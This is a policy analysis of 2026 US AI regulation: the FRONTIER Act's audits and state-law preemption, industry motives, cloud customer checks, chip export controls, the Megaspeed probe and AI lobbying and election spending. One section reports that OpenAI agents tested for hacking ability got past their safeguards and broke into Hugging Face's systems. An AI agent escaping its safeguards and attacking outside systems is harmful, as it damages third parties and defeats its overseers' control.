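The bill protects the licensed verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proves wilful misconduct, but it gives developers no safe harbour. It leaves ordinary state law in place, so victims could still sue a developer for negligence. OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to want protection from lawsuits in exchange for passing an audit, but this bill would offer them something else, in Section 9.

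### Section 9 and the proposal for a floor

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning third-party audits, incident reports or disclosure about catastrophic risks. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI, protect children and apply general laws such as those on negligence. Unlike the June draft, the July text has no expiry date for the audits or the preemption.

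The preemption covers more companies than the federal duties that replace the state laws. The federal audits apply only to developers that exceed the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, whereas Section 9 protects any company that builds an AI model. Under these rules, neither the federal government nor a state could require a catastrophic-risk audit of a developer just below the thresholds, even if that developer had found a way to train a dangerous model cheaply.

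Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that on 19 November Trahan released a new summary under which this ceiling would become a floor, leaving more protective state laws in place. Somebody would still have to decide which law is more protective. Illinois's yearly audit might be stricter than the federal one in some respects and looser in others, and the developer would have an interest in arguing that it was looser overall.

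Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, so Trahan needed less Republican support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

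### The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's endorsement

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability got past their safeguards and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

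The breach embarrassed OpenAI and gave legislators a concrete example. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Wiener, Bores and Illinois representative Daniel Didech called it "a warning shot to us all" and asked the leading companies for an industry-wide safety agreement. Five days later, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory national rules and promised to keep supporting state bills until Congress acted. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the request included independent assessment and pre-release model evaluation.

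On 15 September, Lehane said at a meeting with lawmakers that OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's provision for independent verification. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes the provision as the first federal mandate for third-party assessment that the company had backed. OpenAI supported only parts of the bill.

Two weeks later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord is voluntary. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. A signatory could fire its auditor without breaking the law, although it would break a promise to the president. The accord is therefore weak evidence about whether Google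 or Meta would accept a compulsory audit, but it fits the prediction that they would accept auditors they hire themselves.

The breach probably explains why OpenAI spoke up in September. It can't explain why OpenAI first became willing to accept audits, because Lehane had praised the Illinois law the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. That law is a better explanation, since it meant that a large developer would soon need an auditor anyway. The federal audit duty was not a response to the breach either, because it was already in the June draft.

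OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want outside checks that autumn. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. After the July incident, an independent report would reassure investors more than OpenAI's own word.

### Did companies accept audits, or trade them for preemption?

Developers may have come to accept compulsory audits as a reasonable burden, or they may be putting up with audits to get rid of state laws. Either motive could lead to the same public statement, so it helps to work out what the trade would be worth to them.

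Suppose the federal audit costs a developer $20 million a year. The developer worries that some state will require an outside body to approve each new model before release, which would delay one release a year at a cost of $120 million. Section 9's preemption expressly covers such rules. A developer that saw more than a one in six chance of such a state law would expect to save money by accepting the federal audit in return for the preemption, even if it thought the audit was useless.

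Several facts favour this second explanation. The two trade groups supported a draft that combined frequent audits with a freeze on state laws. Lehane said OpenAI's support for state bills would last until Congress acts. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) points out that OpenAI's president was helping to fund a political campaign group that wants national rules to override state rules. Stan argues that OpenAI's positions are consistent if it mainly wants influence over who writes the rules.

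Other facts are hard to explain as a trade. OpenAI and Anthropic backed California's S.B. 813 and A.B. 1405, which could not override any other state's law. Stan reports that OpenAI also asked California to toughen a state law the company had once fought. In September, OpenAI endorsed the verification provision separately, when it could have endorsed the whole bill, including the preemption clause. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, named third-party auditing as something both large developers and safety advocates already supported.

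OpenAI seems to have accepted audits in which the developer hires the auditor, while also wanting a single federal law. The evidence does not show that it would withdraw its support if it lost the preemption. Anthropic's record on audits is more mixed than its record on liability. It backed the two California bills, but it endorsed S.B. 53 after the audits were removed, and critics judged the federal bill it circulated in October much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Neither company has supported government-assigned auditors with no safe harbour in return, which would refute the earlier prediction about them.

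The proposal for a floor is a much better test of companies' support for audits than anything they said in September. If stricter state laws survive, a company that accepts audits for their own sake should support the verification provision just as strongly, while one that accepted them as part of a trade should lose interest or ask for a delay.

A developer could also take a third position, sincerely accepting one strict audit but objecting to preparing for several different ones. An adviser shouldn't mistake this for the second position. Matt Schruers, head of the trade association CCIA, took roughly this line at a panel on 1 December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies want one consistent national approach.

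Another panellist, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, suggested that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them in federal law. Following his idea, one could ask any company that complains about inconsistent rules whether it would accept the strictest existing state audit as the national one. A company worried only about inconsistency should accept, so one that refuses probably objects to the audit as well.

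### The objection that no agreed audit standard exists

At the same panel, Schruers argued that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and which standards it would apply. He suggested using established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. CCIA represents large technology companies that would benefit from a delay, but lawmakers should still answer the objection. Without an agreed standard, two competent auditors could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions, and a developer could choose the more lenient auditor.

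The objection is weak against the compliance audit, where the standard is the developer's own published safety framework. An auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it promised. A developer could make the audit easy to pass by promising very little, so the FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for every framework.

Schruers has a stronger case against the licensed verifiers, who must judge whether safeguards are good enough. The bill leaves most of the details for later. Each applicant for a licence would propose its own tests and measures, and the Commerce Department would approve them, set minimum requirements for assessments and revoke the licences of verifiers whose methods became obsolete. This would produce working standards sooner than waiting for an international body, though the first verifiers might well use very different ones.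 Financial auditing in the United States began in a similar way. From the early 1930s, federal law required companies selling shares to the public to have their accounts independently audited, but the profession's committee began issuing formal bulletins on accounting practice only in 1939.

The one standard the bill sets is too lenient. It treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The model in the earlier example is worth $5 billion a year to society and has a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion in harm. Its benefits exceed the expected harm of $1 billion, so a verifier could approve it even if the developer had skipped the $300 million measure that would prevent half of that harm. A more useful model could carry more avoidable risk and still pass. To catch the missing measure, the verifier would also have to check whether the developer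 had left out any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent.

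## Checking the record of chipmakers and cloud companies

Bills on audits and liability mostly regulate the companies that train models. Companies that sell or rent out computing power stand to lose more from other rules. If they cared only about profit, cloud companies would object less to audits of developers than to a duty to check their own customers, and chipmakers would resist sales limits and rules that require tracking chips after sale. Most of the evidence comes from American rules on foreign customers and chip exports, whose main purpose is national security.

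### How a supplier's interests differ from a developer's

Suppose a cloud company sells $10 billion of computing a year to foreign customers and keeps $3 billion as profit. Checking the customers' identities costs $50 million a year. If the checks also drive 5% of the business to foreign competitors, the company loses another $150 million in profit, three times the cost of the checks.

A cloud company has much less reason to ask what an AI model can do than the developer that rents its computers. If the model causes a $100 billion accident, victims will probably sue the developer and the public will probably blame it, while the cloud company may lose only a customer.

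A chipmaker earns money when it sells a chip, whatever the buyer does with it later. When chips are scarce, refusing one suspicious buyer costs little because somebody else will buy the chips. Losing a whole country as a market costs far more. Nvidia is therefore likely to resist broad export limits harder than checks aimed at individual smugglers, unless the checks also put off honest buyers.

### The 2024 proposal to check cloud customers

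In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify who their foreign customers were. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, gave two reasons. Hackers were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them, and foreign groups could rent enough computing power to train AI models that would help with such attacks.

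Each cloud company would have had to collect its customers' names, addresses, sources of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses. It would then have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, and of any foreigner who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it. Its foreign resellers would have had to do the same. If the company knew that a foreign customer was going to train a large model that could assist cyberattacks, it would have had to tell the department.

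A company could have avoided the identity checks by running an approved programme to deter abuse. The department also asked whether to require audits of the checks, so the proposal could have led to audits of cloud companies as well as developers.

Amazon's cloud division objected that the rule would be ineffective and risked "driving customers to foreign cloud infrastructure providers", as Friedman reported in *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (2024). Losing those customers is the larger of the two costs in the example above. Microsoft was more willing to compromise and accepted targeted checks, but wanted to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", according to Friedman's *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (2024).

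CCIA, a trade group that represents Google, had "serious concerns" about whether identity checks would work and called the requirements costly. This is weaker evidence about Google than a letter from Google itself would be, because CCIA speaks for many members. NetChoice (2024), another technology trade group, called the checks "hugely burdensome".

Eleven associations, including CCIA and the US Chamber of Commerce, also wrote jointly, arguing in CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) that criminals would give false identities. They added that cloud companies could not readily see how customers trained their models, and that a federal privacy law might bar them from handing over customers' records without a court order or similar legal process. They asked the department to handle the reports on AI training separately and to consider requiring them only for customers from "countries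 of concern".

The software trade group BSA (2024), whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, made the most detailed requests. It accepted that customer checks could help the government see who was developing the most capable models. The table compares BSA's requests with the proposal.

| Subject | Proposed rule | BSA's request |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign training runs to report | Large models that could assist cyberattacks, under technical conditions set by the department | Only runs above a fixed amount of computing, such as 10²⁶ operations |
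| Who reports them | The cloud company | The customer |
| How long to keep records | Two years after the customer last uses or closes the account | At most 90 days |
| Certification of the checks | Every year | Only after a significant change |
| Resellers that make no good-faith effort to prevent abuse | The cloud company closes their accounts | No such duty |
| Criminal penalties | Yes | No |

With the threshold, a duty to report foreign training runs would have covered very few, if any, because the three models that CSIS counted above 10²⁶ operations all came from American companies. BSA's request to make customers report also fits the prediction that cloud companies want developers to carry the burden. A foreign developer that wanted to hide its work would have little reason to report itself.

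The Institute for Security and Technology (2024), a non-profit organisation, shared the industry's objection about false identities. It doubted that identity checks would deter abuse and saw more promise in programmes to detect it. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, instead recommended starting with identity checks, although it acknowledged that they would not stop every malicious user.

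The objection is strong for a hacker who rents a few servers with a stolen credit card, but weaker for someone training a frontier model, who needs thousands of chips for weeks and must pay a very large bill. Such a customer could still hide behind a shell company, which is why the proposal covered owners as well as account holders.

The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies. President Trump had by then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reports on AI training. The change of government is at least as good an explanation for the delay as the industry's comments. The comments are still good evidence of what the companies wanted, and they mostly fit the prediction. Microsoft and BSA are partial exceptions, because they accepted some compulsory checks.

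### Renting chips that a company may not buy

American export rules stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but for years they seemed to let those companies rent the same chips in other countries. A Chinese developer could, for example, use a data centre in Malaysia over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a 2023 rule restricted chips exported "for an entity" based in China but did not expressly mention rented computing.

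The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have closed part of this gap by requiring licences for chip exports around the world, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Kharon, a risk-research firm, the department echoed the industry's criticism that the rule would hold back American innovation. In March 2026, the department also withdrew a later draft rule that would have required American approval for chip exports to any country, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported.

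A new rule on renting computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other restricted countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has such customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

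The rule therefore brings back customer checks, but mainly for data centres abroad. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts US-based companies that meet reporting requirements. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that Google and Microsoft can supply their own data centres in these countries more easily than local competitors can. A strict rule can raise competitors' costs in this way, but the benefit to Google and Microsoft doesn't show that either company asked for the rule.

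The department now argues that the 2023 rule already prohibited this kind of renting. If so, the rule was only partly enforced before November 2026. But the department had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A cloud company that followed this advice was not knowingly exploiting lax enforcement. An adviser should therefore check what officials told companies at the time before treating their conduct as evasion.

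### Chip location checks and Nvidia's objections

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before export. One method is for a server to send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, such a reply would show that the chip is not in mainland China.

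This check would catch someone who moved chips from Malaysia to China, but not a Chinese developer who rented them in Malaysia. Catching the developer would require checking customers. Neither check would show whether a model was safe.

Nvidia's best-known objection is to controls built into chips. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's blog that chips should have no "kill switches" or "backdoors", because hackers could exploit them and customers would lose trust in American technology. He accepted optional software under the customer's control. His argument is strong against letting officials switch off chips remotely, since a hacker who stole that access could disable a hospital's computers. It is much weaker against a check that only reports a chip's location, though even that adds software that could contain flaws.

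The AI OVERWATCH Act threatens Nvidia's sales more directly. Under the version that members of Congress circulated in November 2026, companies could never sell the most advanced chips to China or let Chinese customers use them remotely, according to Lau and colleagues. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

Nvidia spent months seeking permission to sell the H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. Lau and colleagues report that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for this, and the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to allow sales to approved customers. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China. The lobbying still fits the prediction that a chipmaker will work hardest to keep a large market open.

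Nvidia announced stricter compliance measures in November 2026, while Congress was considering new limits. Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that Nvidia's board set up a committee on 17 November to oversee national security policy and compliance with export controls. The company also began requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips.

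That requirement goes against the prediction that chipmakers would oppose tracking after sale, and suggests that Nvidia considers location checks practical for at least some customers. But Nvidia decides which customers must comply and can drop the requirement. It announced the change shortly before Huang was due to testify in Congress, when a voluntary measure might have helped prevent a compulsory one. If Nvidia supported the Chip Security Act, that would be much stronger evidence that its preferences had changed.

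### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia's AI chips, according to a New York Times investigation that Shilov describes in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. American officials suspected that some of these chips had gone to China. Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers and says inspections by American and Malaysian authorities, and by Nvidia, found no violations.

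The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, summarised in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. In June, Commerce agents and Singaporean authorities carried out an on-site check, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal list of companies it would not sell to.

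According to a New York Times report of 9 November 2026, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the investigators in August 2025 to ask for a meeting. He wrote that Jeff Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had given him permission to contact them. The investigators refused. According to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*, some of them feared the contact could compromise the case, because they had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject.

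The Justice Department later asked Commerce to suspend its work and took over the case as a criminal investigation. Officials told the New York Times that the handover was unusual and might have delayed efforts to stop chips from reaching Megaspeed. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Nvidia said it contacted officials to provide information and seek guidance.

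The order of events doesn't prove that Nvidia caused the handover. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* notes that Kessler told the investigators to follow procedure strictly, and there is no evidence he ordered them to share information or change their findings. A criminal case can also lead to heavier punishment than a trade restriction. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed two months before the email, so it probably wasn't trying to protect those sales. It could still have wanted to learn whether it was under investigation.

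The delay in restricting Megaspeed is better evidence of partial enforcement. Commerce could have put the company on its Entity List sooner, which would have required suppliers to get a licence before sending it American technology. Other agencies had proposed this, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had pressed for it for months, according to El País Uruguay's *EE.UU. abre una causa penal contra Megaspeed*. Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the on-site check and two weeks after the New York Times report.

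Delay reduces deterrence even when the eventual penalty is severe. Suppose a smuggling business earns $200 million a year until a trade restriction shuts it down. It earns $100 million if officials act after six months, but about $283 million if they act after 17 months. The restriction can't recover chips that have already reached China.

Nvidia's influence is only one possible cause of the delay. *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025 and that the government had held off listing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT. Trump acknowledged that Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick disagreed about how tough to be with China. A wish to avoid conflict with China could explain all these delays, while Nvidia's sales can't easily explain the one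 over CXMT.

House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, but they have not yet published findings. Useful evidence would include senior officials changing a recommendation after hearing from Nvidia, or the department acting faster against similar companies whose suppliers had not contacted it.

Experts also disagree about how much the listing will do. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by Tom's Hardware, argues that it will barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips, because the department left out a designation that extends the restrictions to goods made abroad. Tom's Hardware replies that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that officials will now refuse Megaspeed licences by default. On that reading, the listing still has a practical effect,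 although it came late.

### Why export rules are an imperfect guide

A company's view of export limits does not reliably predict its view of safety rules. An export ban can remove a whole market, while an audit might only delay a customer's next model. Safety testing also uses computing power, so some safety rules could slightly increase demand for chips. Nvidia could therefore fight export bans and accept audits of developers without contradicting itself.

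The two kinds of rule also protect against different things. Export limits stop a Chinese company from getting advanced chips even if its models are safe, but do nothing about a dangerous model trained in the United States. Someone can oppose export limits because they think cutting off China will encourage it to build a competing chip industry, a reason unrelated to how carefully developers should test their models.

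More direct evidence comes from September 2026, when Huang opposed new AI safety laws but Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord. This suggests that Nvidia prefers promises to legal duties, which fits the profit-only prediction. But one executive's public position and one signature are weaker evidence than Nvidia's long campaign to sell chips to China.

### Cloud companies that also have a stake in models

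Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud computing and also develop models or own shares in developers. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to check customers' identities and report foreign training runs. The reports would have burdened foreign developers that compete with Google's Gemini or Microsoft's partner OpenAI, but the identity checks threatened cloud sales. Amazon and Google's trade group opposed the proposal and Microsoft asked to narrow it, so in this case the companies acted mainly as compute owners.

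Google acted much more like an AI developer than a chipmaker or cloud company on California's S.B. 1047, objecting to the bill's rules for developers. Its position seems to depend on which part of its business would pay. An adviser trying to predict that position should therefore estimate the cost to each part separately, including any loss in the value of Google's shares in other companies.

In February 2024, Microsoft recommended compulsory cybersecurity requirements for every company that provides computing for AI, but opposed a blanket ban on remote access by Chinese companies (Weber, 2024, *Microsoft suggests Commerce Dept. adopt mandatory cybersecurity controls for AI chip providers*). The security requirements would help protect the models of OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested heavily. Like other fixed costs, they would also burden small competitors most. A ban on remote access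 would have cost Microsoft sales. Both positions fit Microsoft's commercial interests, but the security requirements could still be good policy.

Developers may also defend their suppliers. Anthropic asked for the customer checks to be dropped from S.B. 1047, which would have spared its investors Amazon and Google from having to carry them out. It said federal rules already covered the matter, but the Commerce Department's rule was still only a proposal. Anthropic may have expected the department to finish the rule soon, or wanted to avoid the extra paperwork as a customer. Without the state requirement, checks on cloud customers' identities would have depended on a federal rule that the department had still not completed eight months later.

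## Lobbying money and the campaign to override state laws

Companies also spend money to shape AI rules, and American law requires them to disclose some of it. The totals don't show whether a company was trying to strengthen a bill or defeat it. They are more informative when considered alongside federal preemption of state AI laws, a policy that companies have fought over since 2025.

### What the disclosures record

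A company that lobbies the federal government must report every quarter which subjects and bills it discussed, which agencies and houses of Congress it contacted, and how much it spent in total. It doesn't have to say whether it supported a bill, or how much of the total it spent on AI lobbying. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) adds that reported spending does not prove the company got what it wanted.

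OpenAI's lobbying report for July to September 2026 included antitrust protection for sharing information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Its chief lobbyist had said in September that its safety talks with competitors needed no antitrust waiver. OpenAI may still have been asking for protection, or it may have been explaining why existing law was adequate. Apple spent a record $3.1 million on lobbying in the same quarter, but its subjects included tariffs and age checks in app stores, so not all of that money went to AI lobbying.

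Companies can also choose between two definitions of lobbying. Nvidia uses the tax law definition, which includes lobbying of state legislatures, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the federal lobbying law's definition, which does not. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) notes that this rules out an exact comparison.

State filings provide some of the information missing from federal ones. Companies lobbied on S.B. 1047, the RAISE Act and the Illinois bills in state capitals, so federal totals leave out much of that spending. Some states also require more detail. Colorado, for example, makes lobbyists disclose whether they support or oppose a bill.

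Election spending is reported separately from lobbying. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It must name its donors and the candidates it supports or opposes, so its reports show which side it is on even if its advertisements never mention AI. Many non-profit groups can spend without naming their donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million given by AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and such non-profits before the midterms. That total includes money from donors with opposing aims.

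### How much each company spent on lobbying

Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026). Companies don't report their AI lobbying separately, so any such total depends on how the compiler treats their lobbying on other issues. Anthropic spent only slightly more than $1 million on lobbying in its highest quarter that year, and OpenAI did not spend more than $1 million in any quarter until 2026.

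The table gives the 2026 figures. The half-year totals come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays the Financial Times.

| Company | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | Usually over $3 million a quarter |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | At least $2 million in every quarter since 2021 |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | $2.11 million |
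| OpenAI | $2.22 million | $1.53 million |
| Nvidia | About $1.4 million in April–June alone | $2.15 million |

Of these companies, Meta spent the most on lobbying from July to September, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Google and Microsoft spent about as much in the first half of 2026 as in earlier years, while Anthropic nearly tripled its spending and OpenAI nearly doubled. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two spent a combined $3.17 million in the second quarter, which implies about $2.58 million in the first. They spent $3.64 million in the third.

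Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million, but the companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the two definitions, which make the companies' figures hard to compare but do not explain why the total exceeds the sum of those figures. The total probably includes spending that the three reports leave out. Infobae's figure of $6 million for Nvidia in 2025 seems to have the same problem, so it is not comparable with the quarterly figures.

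These sums are small compared with what companies could gain. At its latest rate, Anthropic would spend about $8.4 million a year on federal lobbying, roughly 1% of the $800 million a year that a full liability shield was worth to the rich firm in the earlier example. So a small lobbying budget is weak evidence that a company has little at stake.

### Who paid for the election campaigns

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It had raised $125 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million of that. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million.

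Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. But the company is closer to the network than that suggests. Lehane, its chief lobbyist, advised on setting the network up. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the head of Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit, told a reporter in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders. Both OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company has given any money. An adviser can fairly say that OpenAI's president funds Leading the Future, but not that OpenAI does.

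Public First, a rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Its associated group Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, though Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the super PAC network. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because if Anthropic's money pays for staff and policy campaigns, other donors' money can go to advertisements.

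Meta put $65 million into four super PACs, its largest election investment so far. The PACs backed candidates of both parties in the primaries, particularly in states considering AI laws or a halt to data-centre construction. Meta's California group spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor. But according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026), the PACs returned $25 million to Meta in July and August. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them.

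Groups on both sides of AI regulation spent tens of millions of dollars on the elections, although the head of a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Public First, which supports safeguards, spent more than $63 million by its own count, while its opponent Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The tracker Tech Influence Watch counted $79 million for all AI super PACs, but it covered only House and Senate races, while the networks' totals probably include other campaigns and running costs.

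### How their candidates did

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's win rate was much higher, but it concentrated on safe seats, where most of its candidates would have won anyway. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

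The table lists some of the races where the money was more likely to matter. Most of the figures come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The figure for Valerie Foushee comes from *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
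| North Carolina House seat, Democratic primary | — | Over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), with an allied committee | — | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | About $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | About $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st District | About $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | — | Flint lost |
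| Nebraska, Senate | — | About $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future kept Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, and Public First spent nearly twice as much for Bores as Leading the Future spent against him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores's defeat is therefore a weaker warning to other legislators than it might seem. Two others who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won House seats with Public First's help. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

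In South Carolina, the money became a campaign issue. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. *The AI Election* (2026), by the pressure group Tech Oversight, counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, including one that attacked a North Carolina candidate for accepting AI super PAC support. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry and wanted Democrats to conclude that this message wins votes, but the number of advertisements still suggests that candidates thought it worked. The count doesn't show how much AI mattered compared with voters' other reasons for rejecting Republicans that year.

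### The campaign against state AI laws

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to adopt it. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times and asked for a national transparency standard instead. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. In March, OpenAI had also proposed relief from state rules for companies that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government.

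President Trump then tried to get part of the same result without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Such an order can pressure states, but it cannot override their laws. The office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, made this objection the next day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

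In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The trade association CCIA welcomed the framework the same day. Leading the Future wanted the same kind of national rulebook and backed candidates including Andy Barr, a Republican Senate candidate in Kentucky who supported blocking state AI laws.

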